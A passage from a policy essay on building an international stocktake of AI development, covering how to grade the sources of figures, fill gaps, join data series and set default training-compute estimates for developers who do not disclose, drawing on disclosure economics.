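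*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international registry as part of a larger institution. The observatory would also run a standard incident database, pool data on spending and uses, study AI's effects, offer governments model laws and publish an annual report. Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) made a similar proposal a day earlier. Mulgan and colleagues acknowledge that the observatory would have to win over the United States, China and the major companies. They suggest building the annual report on existing work such as Stanford's AI Index. That would save time, but the observatory would inherit any mistakes in the Epoch AI data that the Index uses.

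Public money could make the trackers' funding more secure. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI describes pooled scientific knowledge as a global public good in which states could invest together, and the same reasoning applies to a database of models or chips. Nearly all of Epoch AI's listed donations come from one funder. Grants from several governments would reduce that dependence, but a government might cut its grant after a tracker published a figure it disliked. Fixing the grants for a full stocktake cycle would reduce that risk. In return, a tracker could deposit dated copies of its data and its rules for classifying models in a public archive.

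### Checking a number

Most of these proposals depend on the consent of companies or states. Reviewers could start with rules that don't.

For every number, they would record who first measured or asserted it, when, and how it reached the stocktake. They would then grade the number by its origin, not by the reputation of whoever repeated it. Google's statement about how much of its code AI writes is still a company statement when the UN panel prints it. One workable set of grades would be:

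| Grade | Origin | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Outsiders measured it and others can repeat the measurement | Score on a public test of a released model |
| B | The source faces legal penalties for a false figure, or an auditor has checked it | A listed company's capital spending |
| C | Outsiders estimated it by a published method | The world's stock of AI chips |
| D | A company stated it and nobody has checked | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
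| E | The figure is leaked, anonymous or untraceable | Anthropic's power capacity, from a rival's memo |

The grades rank how easily somebody could catch a mistake, not how accurate the number is. A grade D figure could be exactly right while a grade C estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, so each number needs a margin of error as well as a grade.

Admitting only peer-reviewed sources would exclude most of the evidence, although it would be a simpler rule. Pouget and colleagues note that much of the best AI research appears outside peer review because the field moves fast. The UN-backed biodiversity panel, IPBES, already accepts government and nonprofit reports that it judges relevant and credible.

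Reviewers would next look for a second source with a different origin. Suppose two estimates of a model's training compute each have a 90% chance of being within a factor of 10 of the truth. Averaging them on a logarithmic scale narrows that margin to a factor of about 5 if their errors are independent. The margin stays at 10 if both estimates come from the same chip sales figures, so publishing a margin of 5 would overstate the precision.

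When two sources with different origins differ by far more than their margins of error, the reviewer should print both estimates. Averaging the two estimates of Huawei's chip production, 200,000 and 805,000, would give about 500,000, which neither source supports.

### Filling a gap

When a number is missing, reviewers can publish an estimated range and name the method, such as "from chips and training time" or "from test scores". They should also show how much of any total comes from estimates. A total for computing power deserves more confidence if developers reported 90% of it than if they reported 20%.

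The stocktake should give the reason for each empty entry. The developer may have refused to answer, not measured the quantity, or never received the question. To tell these apart, reviewers would have to send every developer the same questions by the same date and publish a list of who answered what.

### When a source stops

If a source closes or changes its method, reviewers should keep the old series as it was, mark its last year and start a new series beside it. The two should overlap for at least a year if possible. These invented counts of models show why:

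| Year | Old tracker | New tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 80 | – |
| 2027 | 100 | 130 |
| 2028 | Closed | 156 |

A chart that joined the two series at 2028 would show a jump from 100 to 156, or 56%, but the rise within the new series is only 20%. Most of the jump comes from the change of tracker, because the new one counts 1.3 times as many models as the old one for the same year. If readers need a single line, reviewers can multiply the old values by 1.3, which gives 104, 130 and 156, and label the first value as adjusted. This assumes the ratio was also 1.3 in 2026, which reviewers could test with a longer overlap.

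Sources often stop without warning, but reviewers may still be able to create an overlap between the old and new figures by applying the new method to earlier years. For example, if a developer stops publishing its training compute, reviewers can estimate the compute for the last few models that have published values. If each estimate is twice the published value, they have a reason to halve their estimates for newer models, provided that the developer still trains models in much the same way.

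If data from a withdrawn source and its replacement do not overlap, the chart should show a gap. A stocktake could make such gaps rarer by asking its voluntary sources for a year's notice before they withdraw and a final copy of their data.

### One silent developer, reported three ways

Suppose a developer won't disclose the training compute of its largest model. Outsiders estimate it at 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They give a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 10 of that estimate, a margin Epoch AI labels "Likely". Reviewers could report the central value, the range from 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>27</sup>, or the upper bound as a conservative default.

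The choice affects which developers have a reason to disclose. We assume for now that developers want to look small, perhaps because governments are considering a limit on training compute. The table shows how much smaller or larger four developers would look if they replaced the reviewers' value with the true one.

| True training compute, in FLOP | If reviewers had used the central value | If reviewers had used the upper bound |
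|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4 times smaller | 40 times smaller |
| 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | No change | 10 times smaller |
| 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4 times larger | 2.5 times smaller |
| 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 15 times larger | 1.5 times larger |

Only the first developer gains by disclosing under the central value, while the first three gain under the upper bound. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about half of all developers in this position would gain under the central value and about 95% under the upper bound.

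The range describes the evidence best, but its effect on developers is harder to predict. A developer whose true value is near the bottom would gain by disclosing it if readers worried about the top of the range, while one near the top might prefer to stay silent and let readers assume something in the middle.

Reviewers sometimes need only a range. In this example, the whole range lies above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so they could treat the model as above it without choosing a single value. California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP falls inside the range, and the chance that the model exceeds it is about 69%. Reviewers could use a default to decide how to treat the model until the developer answers.

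Using the upper bound as the default is harsh, because it is ten times the central value. Kyoto's reviewers aimed for the 75th percentile, which here would be about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 2.6 times the central value. With that default, about three-quarters of developers would still gain by disclosing.

This reverses if developers want to look big. A company trying to impress investors, or a government that wants to rank among the leading AI powers, would welcome a default of 2 × 10<sup>27</sup>, so the unfavourable value for them would be the lower bound, 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Many developers probably want to look small to regulators and large to investors, so no single default would be unfavourable in every use. Reviewers should therefore publish the range as their finding and keep the default in a separate column, for decisions where it is clear whether a high or a low estimate is the cautious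 one.

### Why silence should look bad, and often doesn't

The case for a conservative default rests on an economic argument in Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). Grossman imagines a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie, but may be vague. If the seller says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to reveal the true number.

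Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them. The buyer does best to treat anything withheld with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling. The best sellers disclose first, which makes the silent ones look worse, so the best of those disclose next. This continues until only the worst seller, who gains nothing by disclosing, is left.

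The same process would work on the silent developers in the example if they all wanted to look small. Reviewers would first assume 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for each, and every developer below that value would disclose. The rest must then be above it, so reviewers would raise their central estimate for them, and more would disclose.

| Round | Share of developers still silent at the start | Reviewers' central estimate for them, in FLOP |
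|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 2 | 50% | 5.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 3 | 25% | 1.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 4 | 12.5% | 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 5 | 6.25% | 2.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

The upper bound of 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> falls between the fourth and fifth rounds. With a stocktake every five years, reaching the fourth round would take 15 years. A conservative default would in effect give the result of this reasoning sooner.

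Most leading AI developers withhold their training compute, and readers don't seem to treat them as the worst. This departs from the basic unravelling result, in which companies disclose because readers assume the worst of those that don't. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions that the result needs, and several don't hold for AI.

A default for silent developers works only if they would lose nothing by disclosing. Writing down a total takes almost no effort, but the figure may be valuable to rivals. Suppose a developer will disclose its total only if that makes it look at least four times smaller. With a default of 2 × 10<sup>27</sup>, only developers at or below 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> would disclose, or about 74% of developers instead of 95%. The silent group would then include companies that are merely protective of their methods, so it would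 be wrong to treat silence as proof of a huge training run.

The audience must also be able to verify the answer. Grossman assumes that buyers can check a seller's statement at no cost, as they can by opening the box. Nobody outside a closed developer can check its stated training compute this way. Milgrom adds that the buyer must be able to detect that something is missing. Readers can notice an empty row for a released model, but not the absence of a model they have never heard of.

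Many readers fail to draw the right conclusion when information is missing. In a laboratory game, Jin, Luca and Martin (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021) found that people revealed private information when it was favourable and hid it when it wasn't. Many recipients weren't sceptical enough about the missing information unless they got repeated feedback. If reviewers print a default wherever information is missing, readers don't have to draw the conclusion themselves.

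Sellers must also know their own quality. Developers can work out their training compute, but may never have run a particular safety test. Dranove and Jin warn that a duty to disclose can discourage research. For example, a drug company that must publish every finding on side effects might do fewer studies. A default for safety tests should therefore apply equally to a developer that didn't run the test and one that won't share the result, so that a company can't avoid the default by saying it didn't test.

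Grossman's example of the apples also suggests a compromise for developers with valuable secrets. A developer could state only a ceiling, such as "at most 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP", and an auditor could confirm it from computing records. Sceptical readers would assume the true value was at the ceiling, but that is a quarter of the default, and rivals wouldn't learn the exact figure.

### Penalties, inflated totals and false reports

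Developers may see a default value as a punishment for keeping information secret when the law allows it. Reviewers can reduce resentment by applying the same percentile to everyone, giving each developer time to reply before publication, and labelling the value as the reviewers' own. The default would still put some pressure on developers, which is necessary because they would have no reason to answer if they didn't mind it.

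A default could also distort comparisons between countries. Suppose three Chinese developers disclose their compute, three American developers don't, and all six models really used 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the stocktake used the upper bound for each silent developer, the American total would be ten times the Chinese one. Governments on both sides could quote that gap for their own purposes.

For this reason defaults shouldn't enter national or global totals. But adding up central values is wrong too, and usually gives too low a total. An estimate of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> that is wrong by a factor of 10 could be 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> too high or 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> too low, and the larger errors dominate a sum. For ten silent developers with independent errors, the methods give:

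| Method | Total for ten developers, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Add the central values | 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Add the average expected values | 5.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Add the upper bounds | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

The middle figure is the right one for a total. The last figure is almost certainly too high, because all ten developers are very unlikely to be near the top of their ranges at once.

False reports are a more serious danger. A developer whose model used 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP could claim 10<sup>26</sup>. That claim would be half the default if reviewers used the central value, but a twentieth of it if they used the upper bound, so a higher default makes lying more rewarding. Reviewers could print an unchecked claim beside the default, with a grade of D, and remove the default only after an auditor had examined the computing records. They should question the company about a claim far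 outside the estimated range, though the estimate might be the one that is wrong. Some lies would still go undetected, since an audit at the second level isn't designed to catch a determined fraud.

### Withdrawn access and unwelcome sources

Auditors and reviewers can lose access that companies grant voluntarily. Even a signed agreement may expire before the next stocktake, as Britain's three-year agreement with Google DeepMind could if stocktakes are held five years apart. Reviewers could publish the end date of every access agreement and announce when a company withdraws. They could also ensure that each important indicator has at least one source that no developer can withdraw, even if that source is less precise. Audit findings need to expire too, and Brundage and colleagues want this to happen automatically once a finding's main assumptions no longer hold, for instance after a major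 change to the system.

States can also block evidence. Pouget and colleagues write that an IPCC report typically takes five to seven years, with line-by-line approval by 195 governments, and that critics accuse the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions to reach a compromise. A government could similarly object to an unflattering chip estimate on the grounds that a foreign nonprofit made it.

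Morse and colleagues suggest a way around the single-state veto. In their design, a council of 40 states could change the experts' text only by a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all 40 took part. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but only a large bloc could remove a figure.

Reviewers could further protect their sources by having states approve the grading rules before any data arrive. A government that had already accepted published estimates as grade C evidence would find it harder to reject one because it disliked the result. The government could still offer a better number and show where it came from, and reviewers would grade that number by the same rules.
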